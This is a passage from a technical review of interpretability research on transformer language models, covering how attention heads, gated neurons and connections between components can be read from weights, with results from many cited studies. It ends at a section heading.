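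Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They first trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features, on the output of each head. They then used the QK and value weights to find pairs of input features that should switch on each output feature. About 100 such rules described most output features well, though the rules worked less well in later layers. In the first layer alone, over a quarter of the features also had a distractor, an input that draws attention away and suppresses the feature. For example, one feature responded to the end of web addresses unless "twitter" appeared earlier in the text. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a rule also contained its distractor, and inserting more copies of the distractor weakened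 the feature further. They also found a few features that depended on how often a word such as "games" had appeared. Looking at texts where a feature is active would rarely reveal its distractor, because the distractor is absent from those texts. Finding it from the weights requires comparing their entries with one another.

### Testing the tables in larger models

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the OV table into a general method, which they call MAPS. They collected pairs of tokens for 20 relations, such as country to capital, word to first letter, adjective to comparative and English to Spanish. A head's score for a relation $R$ is the share of its pairs $(s,t)$ for which $t$ is among the $k$ largest entries in row $s$ of $M$:

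$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } t \text{ in the top } k \text{ of row } s}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

$k$ was 10 for most relations, or 25 for the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for each concept. One head in GPT-2 xl scored 0.98 for capitals, meaning it ranked the right city in the top ten for 42 of 43 countries. Using the lowest entries instead of the highest gives a score for suppressing the same relation.

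Elhelo and Geva applied the method to six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B, and counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. As a check, they replaced the OV matrices with random ones of similar size. In five of the models, no random matrix reached 15%. In GPT-2 xl, five out of 1,200 did, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

Elhelo and Geva then tested whether the scores matched what the heads did when the model ran. In one test, they gave the model prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output promoted "London". Across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between this result and the score from the weights was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations when each head could attend only to the word in question. It was lower for three relations, including products and their makers (0.46). Letting the heads attend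 freely changed the correlation little for many relations but reduced it for others, from 0.67 to 0.36 for a word's last letter and from 0.78 to 0.62 for compound words.

A correlation doesn't show that the model relies on these heads, so Elhelo and Geva also set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of the prompt. They compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random heads.

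| Model | Task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B | Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Noun to pronoun | 35 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
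| Llama-3.1 70B | Country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

In Pythia 12B, removing the heads selected for capitals left accuracy on two other tasks at about 0.9. The method had therefore identified, from the weights alone, a group of heads that the model needed for capitals but not for those two tasks. However, the group was large, at 75 heads, and most of them had weak scores, since only 31 heads in the model passed the 15% threshold for capitals. The method worked less consistently in the Llama models, where removing the heads for some relations had almost no effect, possibly because other components were doing the same job.

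Reading every head can reveal ones that earlier studies missed. Researchers had already identified the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences by copying a name. MAPS classified all the main ones correctly and found 25 previously unrecognised heads that copy or suppress names. Studies of a single task tend to miss such heads because the heads may be active only on other prompts.

### Describing a head without a list of relations

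Testing heads against a list of relations can only find relations on that list. To describe heads without a preset list, Elhelo and Geva looked for the tokens on which each head acts most strongly, measured by how much the OV matrix lengthens or shortens their embeddings. Taking the largest entries in the table instead would favour tokens with long embedding vectors and might cover only one or two rows. They then gave GPT-4o the 30 strongest source tokens for each head, with the five highest entries in each token's row, and asked it to describe any pattern.

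GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One head in Pythia linked units of time to longer ones, such as weeks to months, months to years and years to decades. Another linked historical figures to dates, such as Napoleon to 1800. The share of heads with a described pattern was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, but between 20% and 60% in the early and last ones. Five graduate students checked a sample and agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern. In most of the other cases, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see, so 62% is probably too high.

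These descriptions also depend on the vocabulary. The table can only show operations that map one token to another, which excludes idioms and anything based on position. Words made of several tokens are less of a problem. When Elhelo and Geva tested them, the scores from single tokens predicted the heads' outputs about as well as they did for single-token words in 53 of 64 comparisons.

### What the tables leave out

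An OV table does not show which tokens the head attends to. A head in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small scored 0.88 for copying names. When the model ran on the prompt "This is a document about", followed by a name, the head promoted the name in only 23% of cases. It did so in 92% of cases when the prompt gave examples of names being repeated. MAPS could not have predicted the difference, because the OV matrix was the same in both cases and MAPS does not analyse the QK matrix.

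Adding the QK table would not fully solve the problem, because both tables describe tokens as they enter the model. When a later head reads the stream, each position also contains the output of every earlier layer. If $r$ is the sum of those outputs, the head receives $e_s + r$, but the table covers only $e_s$. For example, the row for "it" cannot show what the head does once earlier layers have added information about the noun that "it" refers to. The QK table leaves out even more of the attention scores, because each score multiplies two such sums. Even in a two-layer model, the second layer's scores include terms in which first-layer heads have shaped the query, the key or both, and the QK table covers only the term in which they shaped neither.

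Elhelo and Geva partly corrected for this by passing the embeddings through the model's first MLP before building the tables. They did this for every model except Llama-3.1 70B, where the tables worked better without it. A similar problem affects a head's output, which later layers can transform before it reaches the unembedding. Translating internal vectors into tokens assumes that the vectors already use the same directions as the output vocabulary, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, identifies as the main limitation of the approach. This limitation may be why the early layers are so hard to describe.

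Reading a head from its weights also omits layer normalisation's scaling factor, which researchers cannot fold into the weights. This factor changes the size of a head's effect in an OV table, but not the order of the tokens in a row. It matters more for attention. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 share the attention 73% to 27%, but if the normalisation doubles both scores, the split becomes 88% to 12%. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) takes the final normalisation into account when choosing the tokens most strongly associated with a head, but researchers still have to run the model to find the factor for a particular text.

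### Several functions in one head

Singular value decomposition avoids some of these problems, because it describes a head by directions in the residual stream instead of by tokens. Applied to the QK matrix, it splits the attention score between the current position $x_i$ and an earlier position $x_j$ into separate terms:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_n \sigma_n\,(u_n \cdot x_i)(v_n \cdot x_j)$$

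Each term has one direction for the current position and one for the earlier position, and it contributes little unless the vector at each position has a large component along the matching direction. A head with 64-dimensional queries and values has up to 64 terms in each of its two matrices, so it could in principle do many different things.

In 2022, researchers translated the singular directions of GPT-2 medium's weights into tokens and found that many directions produced groups of clearly related tokens. In one late head, the groups were about reading, writing and social media. They judged that 70% to 80% of the 50 strongest directions in the later layers were interpretable. Deleting a direction mostly affected the logits of related tokens.

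There are two reasons to be cautious about interpreting singular directions. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two directions gives an equally valid decomposition, so neither direction means anything on its own. Singular directions are also always perpendicular, whereas a model's features need not be. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated the second problem using a small artificial model whose features they could see directly. It stored 20 features in 10 dimensions and had one head, which they trained to attend when the current token contained one particular feature and the earlier token contained another. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose two directions matched the two features. Those features had also become perpendicular to all the others, which reduced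 interference. The same happened with 20 pairs of features in a larger version of the model.

Franco and colleagues proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if they overlap only slightly. Nobody can observe a real model's features, so the evidence there is indirect. If the directions match features, a few terms of the sum should account for most of the attention score on any given input, and Franco and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 and Pythia.

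Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used singular directions to study one of the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small. Copying names is only part of what this head does. Its strongest direction responded to the first token of a text 20 to 25 times more strongly than to any other. The seventh separated names from actions. In a sentence about Jerry and Mary going to school, "Mary" scored 2.78 on this direction and "went" scored −4.33. The 28th responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention.

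To find which directions the model needed, Ahmad and colleagues trained a mask to keep as few as possible while preserving the model's predictions. In the name-copying task, about 9% of the directions were enough for an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. The selected directions preserved the model's behaviour much better than the same number of those with the largest singular values, so a large singular value is a poor guide to whether a task needs a direction. The masks worked less well on a number-comparison task, where the reduced model matched the original's answer only a third of the time. Training the masks also required running the model, so this evidence doesn't come from the weights alone.

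In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the three strongest directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B, based on the texts that activated them. Many labels predicted new examples well, but Cho and colleagues warn that this proves little, because such methods can produce plausible labels even for random directions. They therefore tested some directions by deleting them. One head, which made "pumpkin" attend to an earlier "Halloween", had a pair of directions labelled as festivals and seasonal events. Setting that pair's singular value to zero disrupted this attention. A researcher who studied the head only on texts about holidays would have missed another of its pairs, which responded to phrases about where someone comes from.

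## Reading neurons from their weights

A neuron is easier to read than an attention head in one respect, because it reads only the residual stream at its own position, while a head's effect depends on which earlier tokens it attends to. But there are so many neurons that reading them is difficult. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000, compared with 1,024 attention heads.

### The three vectors of a gated neuron

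A neuron in GPT-2 has one vector of input weights. Most recent models, including Llama and Qwen, use gated neurons, which have two: a gate vector $g$ and an input vector $r$. If $x$ is the normalised residual stream, the neuron's activation is

$$a = \text{Swish}(g \cdot x)\,(r \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the neuron adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is its output vector. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into almost nothing. The gate therefore mostly determines whether the neuron fires, while $r \cdot x$ determines the sign.

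Suppose the gate score $g \cdot x$ is 3, so that Swish gives 2.86. The neuron then adds $5.7w$ to the stream if $r \cdot x$ is 2 and subtracts $5.7w$ if $r \cdot x$ is −2. With a gate score of −6, it would add or subtract only $0.03w$.

Positive and negative activations have opposite effects because the neuron has only one output vector, $w$. If adding $w$ makes "hot" more likely and "cold" less likely, subtracting it does the reverse. Positive and negative activations occur on different texts, so researchers often describe them separately, as the neuron's two poles. Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary, since reversing the signs of both $r$ and $w$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

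However, Swish is slightly negative for moderately negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28. A nearly closed gate can therefore reverse the sign of the activation, and the effect isn't negligible if $r \cdot x$ is large.

### Key-value memories and the turn away from neurons

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed viewing an MLP layer as a key-value memory. A neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and its output weights are the value that the layer retrieves when the key matches. Researchers can translate the value into words by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, much as they do with a head's OV matrix. This works best in the last layers, where little further computation can change the result.

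The memory is readable only if each key matches something coherent, and many keys seemed not to. For example, Anthropic's announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had already set out the leading explanation, superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer. Much of the field then began studying learned features instead of neurons.

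Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a network's features can be perpendicular and still not line up with individual neurons. Learned features also have a drawback. They reconstruct the activations imperfectly, so any explanation built from them includes an error term that nobody can interpret.

### What the vectors show without running the model

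*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the gate, input and output vectors of every neuron in 12 models. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If a neuron's input and output vectors are similar, the neuron adds more of something already in the stream, which the paper calls enrichment. If they are opposed, the neuron removes something already in the stream, which the paper calls depletion. When the gate vector is perpendicular to both, the effect is conditional. For example, a neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only where the model predicts a verb.

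In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons wrote along a direction they also read, if any similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 counts as a match. The share reached about half in layers 7 to 11, and over 80% of these neurons did conditional enrichment. The pattern was broadly the same in all 12 models. The typical neuron added to what it read in the early and middle layers and subtracted from it in the last few. Earlier work had found roughly the reverse in GPT-2, whose neurons have no gates. The similarities were rarely close to 1, so enrichment usually means adding something related, such as "Dublin" in response to "Ireland".

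This kind of analysis covers every neuron and needs no sample texts, but similar meanings don't always have similar vectors. For example, a gate vector (1, 0) and an input vector (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to a word whose direction is (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It makes a neuron more selective, because the gate and input scores must both be positive for the neuron to fire strongly in the positive direction.

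Even a correct reading of the vectors can give a wrong idea of what a neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose input vector points towards the word "again", while its gate and output vectors point away from it. By its weights, this is a depletion neuron. But after words such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate score is slightly negative and the input score is positive. If the gate score were −1 and the input score 4, Swish would turn the gate score into −0.27, and multiplying that by 4 would give an activation of about −1.1. Because the activation is negative, the output vector is subtracted, which makes "again" more likely. The neuron therefore reinforces the prediction we would expect it to remove. This behaviour is consistent with the weights, but Gerstner and Schütze noticed it by looking at texts.

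*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) shows that certain first-layer attention heads in GPT-2 small build roughly linear summaries of the surrounding text. The weights and a single calibration text are then enough to identify which first-layer neurons respond to which properties of the context. One of these neurons distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method can find such neurons even if they never fired on the calibration text.

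Researchers have also looked for several meanings in one neuron's weights. One method rotates the weights to find directions that favour a few vocabulary tokens far more than the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, removing one of these directions selectively stopped the neuron from responding to particular inputs or promoting a particular concept. The method can therefore use vocabulary alone to identify parts of a neuron that matter when the model runs, but it can only find meanings that single tokens express.

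### Circuits made of neurons

None of this shows which neurons a model relies on for a given task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and compared neurons directly with learned features. They argue that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons because researchers measured the MLP's output in the coordinates of the residual stream, which, unlike neurons, have no meaning of their own.

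Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences where a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The parents are". They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the singular and plural versions by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the choice of verb. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed all the others at their average activations. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating those neurons instead removed nearly all of that preference.

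Circuits made from the features of sparse autoencoders were about the same size as the neuron circuits, while circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP output were about 100 times larger. Neurons still did somewhat worse than learned features when scored with an older method, integrated gradients. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues froze the attention patterns, normalisation factors and gates at their values for each input before calculating the effects. They got similar results in two Gemma 2 models.

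They then asked the chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling each group's activations up or down changed the model's answer in the expected way for five of the six. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

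These interventions are good evidence that the neurons behave as described on these questions. They provide less evidence about the 234 neurons left out of the diagram. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still do the same thing on all of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, therefore judge a neuron's output separately from the inputs that make it fire. Their best example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model toward "John", both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the texts would find passages about hacking and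 the Bible, and might conclude that the neuron does two unrelated things. An automated description based on such texts doesn't mention the name at all.

The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative. If the gate score were 2 and the input score −3, the activation would be −5.3 and the neuron would add $-5.3w$. Because $-w$ promotes "John", a researcher who translated $w$ would read the wrong pole. The output weights show what each pole would write, but researchers need the gate and input scores on real text to tell which pole the model uses.

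Shone and Dunlap translated output vectors with the J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The J-lens supplies one matrix per layer, based on how small changes to the stream at that layer affect later computation. It therefore accounts for the ways later layers can transform a vector before it reaches the unembedding. But each matrix is an average over many positions in sample texts, so the translation depends on those texts as well as the weights. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that some positions corrupt the average, and they got more reliable readings by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor results.

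Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. By switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers, they also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes reading weights much more practical, because otherwise each layer would need its own dictionary of what vectors mean. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which suggests that changing one neuron is usually not enough to edit a fact. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

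A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful without further training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

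### How many jobs a neuron has

The broadest claim for neurons comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Its preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor related uses. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

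Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have several unrelated functions because the tool used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next. Other neurons seem to mix unrelated meanings because of what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually takes on neighbouring meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its final set of inputs looks arbitrary unless one knows the steps in between.

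The essay also reinterprets a famous piece of evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread across several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that none do. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. This seriously challenges the original examples. It is weaker evidence about language models, where Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

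In a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each run, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier components made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

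AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. A model that had read a description could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, though this test is fairly easy because most random passages have nothing to do with any given neuron. Two other tests were more demanding. Using a description to simulate an ablated neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. The descriptions also helped to produce texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results mainly concern strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range.

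The first result attracted a quick reply. A group called inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but a larger number of them:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
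|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure also left out one expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. These results mean that a full account of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they don't show that individual neurons are hard to describe.

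The results may also depend on which texts are used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations are most valuable on unusual inputs, and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A 2.9% average increase in loss could include much larger increases on such rare texts.

### Whether neurons are the right unit

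Some of the disagreement is about what "polysemantic" means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether it fires on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role. The "John" neuron fails the first but arguably meets the second, so a reader can accept all of Shone and Dunlap's measurements and still call the neuron polysemantic.

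Researchers also disagree about how models store knowledge. Supporters of superposition argue that a model can store far more facts than it has neurons, so it must use combinations of neurons that make no sense one neuron at a time. The alternative is that the neurons in these combinations can be understood individually. In Arora and colleagues' circuit, neurons for Texas and neurons for capitals both contribute to "Austin", and at least one of the capital neurons helps with other states too. Reusing neurons lets a model store many facts without giving each its own neuron. This resembles what Shone and Dunlap found, although neither study examined more than a small part of a model's knowledge.

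Even then, the most useful unit might be a group of neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) looks for small sets of neurons that fire together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups steered behaviour better than the features of sparse autoencoders, and related features reused the same combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* makes a stronger case against using single neurons as the unit of explanation. In the image model AlexNet, the directions along which activations varied most gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons did, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so it lacks the architectural changes that Cammarata credits with making neurons clearer.

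In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that both sides could be right about different parts of the model. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In that case, a neuron could have one clear function while its weights still looked messy, because its gate, input and output vectors are all directions in the residual stream. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, even two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a neuron's output vector will slightly raise or lower the scores of thousands of tokens unrelated to its function.

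## Measuring connection strength between components

Studying heads and neurons one at a time does not show which of them work together. A later component can use an earlier one's output only if it reads some of the directions that the earlier one writes. The virtual weight that measures this connection is a single number for two neurons, but for two heads it is the product of the later head's matrix and the earlier head's. In GPT-2 small this product is a 768-by-768 matrix, so researchers need a way to summarise it.

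Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for pairs of heads, usually called the composition score. Wang extended it to every kind of component under the name coupling coefficient. If $W$ is the matrix of the component that writes and $R$ the matrix of the component that reads, the score is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the reader doubles the first and leaves the second unchanged. Its norm is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2} = 2.24$. A writer that adds a vector of length 1 along the first dimension gives $C = 2/2.24 = 0.89$, and one that adds it along the second gives $1/2.24 = 0.45$.

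The squares of these two scores are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 1/2. Averaging over writers that point in every possible direction gives the same result. In a stream with $d$ dimensions, the average of $C^2$ over random orientations is exactly $1/d$, however strongly the two components use their various directions. This chance level is 1/768 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

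The score measures how selectively two components are aligned, which is different from how much information could pass between them. If the reader and the writer in the example both passed on everything unchanged, $C^2$ would be 1/2, no higher than chance. The score reaches 1 only if both components use the same single direction. The score also doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights. Dividing all of a writer's weights by 100 leaves $C$ unchanged, so a component that writes almost nothing can still have a high score.

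### Three ways to connect two heads

A head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways. In the table, $W_{OV}$ belongs to the earlier head and the matrices marked with a prime belong to the later one.

| Type | Product | What the earlier head changes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | $W_{QK}'^{\top} W_{OV}$ | what the later head looks for |
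| K-composition | $W_{QK}' W_{OV}$ | which earlier positions match |
| V-composition | $W_{OV}' W_{OV}$ | what the later head copies |

With V-composition, the two heads act like a single extra head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token can together fetch information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues found that such combinations contributed little in a two-layer model without MLPs, though they suspected larger models use them more. Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention pattern, which lets the head find positions it could not find from the tokens alone.

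### How two heads make an induction head

The best-known product of K-composition is the induction head. If a text mentions "Ann Lee" and later reaches "Ann" again, an induction head attends back to "Lee", the token that followed the earlier "Ann", and copies it, so "Lee" becomes more likely to come next. The head has to identify "Lee" by the token before it, but the embedding of "Lee" contains no information about that token.

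An earlier head supplies that information. It attends to the previous token, so at "Lee" it adds $W_{OV}\,e_{\text{Ann}}$ to the stream, where $e_{\text{Ann}}$ is the embedding of "Ann". When the model reaches the second "Ann", the induction head's attention score for "Lee" includes the term

$$e_{\text{Ann}}^\top \,(W_{QK}'\,W_{OV})\, e_{\text{Ann}}$$

For the head to work on any text, this term must be large when the two tokens are the same and small when they differ. The composition score measures only the size of the matrix in brackets, which is the K-composition product, so Elhage and colleagues also checked the eigenvalues of the matching term and of the OV circuits in their two-layer model. For the induction heads, both sets of eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, as matching and copying would require. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where they couldn't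 rely on which words usually go together.

Their original diagram of the model showed K-composition with a single previous-token head and no other significant connections. This was partly due to a bug in their code, which rearranged the matrices in each product as a shortcut. Rearranging them preserves the eigenvalues but changes the norm. The corrected diagram still shows the connection to the previous-token head, but it also shows two of the induction heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

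*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) looked for the same match in realistic language models. Multiplying the QK matrices of induction heads by the OV matrices of previous-token heads gave products with large entries on the diagonal, like a matrix that matches each vector with itself. Shuffling the QK or OV matrices among the highest-scoring heads reduced correct predictions only mildly, while substituting matrices from random heads reduced them much more. This suggests that the two types of head communicate through a shared set of directions instead of each pair having its own.

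### Narrow channels between heads

In ordinary models, the score for two whole heads can be too noisy to use. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studied the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had shown that a duplicate-token head detects the repeated name, that inhibition heads use its output to reduce a mover head's attention to "John", and that the mover head then copies "Mary". Yet the pairs of heads known to pass information to each other did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

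Merullo and colleagues obtained much clearer scores by using singular value decomposition to split each writing head into its 64 rank-one pieces and scoring the pieces separately. A whole head's $C^2$ is a weighted average of the values for its pieces, so low values for 63 pieces can easily mask a high value for the other one. One piece of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above that head's average, and the duplicate-token head communicated through two of its pieces.

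To test whether the model used these channels, they deleted pieces one at a time. Deleting an inhibition head's highest-scoring piece generally reduced the mover head's preference for "Mary" over "John" by 7% to 14%, although for one of the four inhibition heads it made little difference. They also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of the vector that its strongest piece writes. Depending on the multiple, the mover head avoided either the first name or the second, whatever the names were, so the channel carries information about position rather than about a particular name.

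The same channels affected a different task, in which the model reads a list of objects, then a second list with one missing, and has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues adjusted three inhibition pieces according to the right answer's position in the first list. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects and reached about 51% with eight, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. This shows that these pieces help control which object the model picks, though it isn't a practical improvement because the adjustment requires knowing the answer's position.

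For K-composition, they found no piece that stood out between a previous-token head and an induction head. This may be because the channel has to carry enough information for the induction head to recognise any token in the vocabulary. That probably takes many directions, while one is enough to distinguish the first name from the second.

Merullo and colleagues started from one inhibition piece already known to matter and used the scores to recover almost the whole name-copying circuit without running the model. They then looked for heads that nobody had linked to the mover head. The one with the strongest connection tended to attend from a verb to a plausible object, for example from "eating" to "pork" but much less from "drinking" to "pork". Adding its output direction to the stream, however, changed the mover head's attention inconsistently. The score had helped them find a head worth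 studying, but they could not tell from it what the connection was for.

The method is also harder to apply to models with rotary position embeddings, which most recent models use. The effect of these embeddings on an attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens, so no single QK matrix is right for every distance.

### Different scores give different rankings

The composition score gives the most weight to the directions with the largest singular values. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* proposes ignoring the singular values and comparing only which directions two heads use. In GPT-2 small, an output matrix writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, and a query, key or value matrix reads from another. The projection kernel measures their overlap:

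$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The angles $\theta_i$ come from pairing the directions of the two subspaces so that each pair is as close as possible. If the subspaces share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel is 10. For two random subspaces, it averages $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two scores rank connections similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But for pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs this way would weaken the correlation between any two scores. Still, researchers usually want to study the strongest connections, and which ones they find depends largely on the score they use.

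The researchers compared the two rankings by checking how well the top pairs in each picked out the 36 heads, out of 144, that they had labelled using the name-copying task. On a measure where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would get roughly 0.25, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The projection kernel also did better on average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. However, three other similarity measures scored higher than it did for connections through values in GPT-2 small, and it missed some known connections, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of an inhibition head. The test also favours whichever score suits this one task, and pairs that look like mistakes could be important for something else.

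The ranking revealed one head in the fifth layer that had unusually large overlaps with many others, both in what it reads from the residual stream and in what it writes to it. This head attends mostly to its own position, so it may pass on information from earlier heads, but the stream would carry that information forward anyway.

Preparing the weights differently can also change composition scores. For example, folding layer normalisation into the neighbouring matrices changes the scores substantially without changing the model's predictions. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both prepared the weights in the same way.

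### A map of every connection

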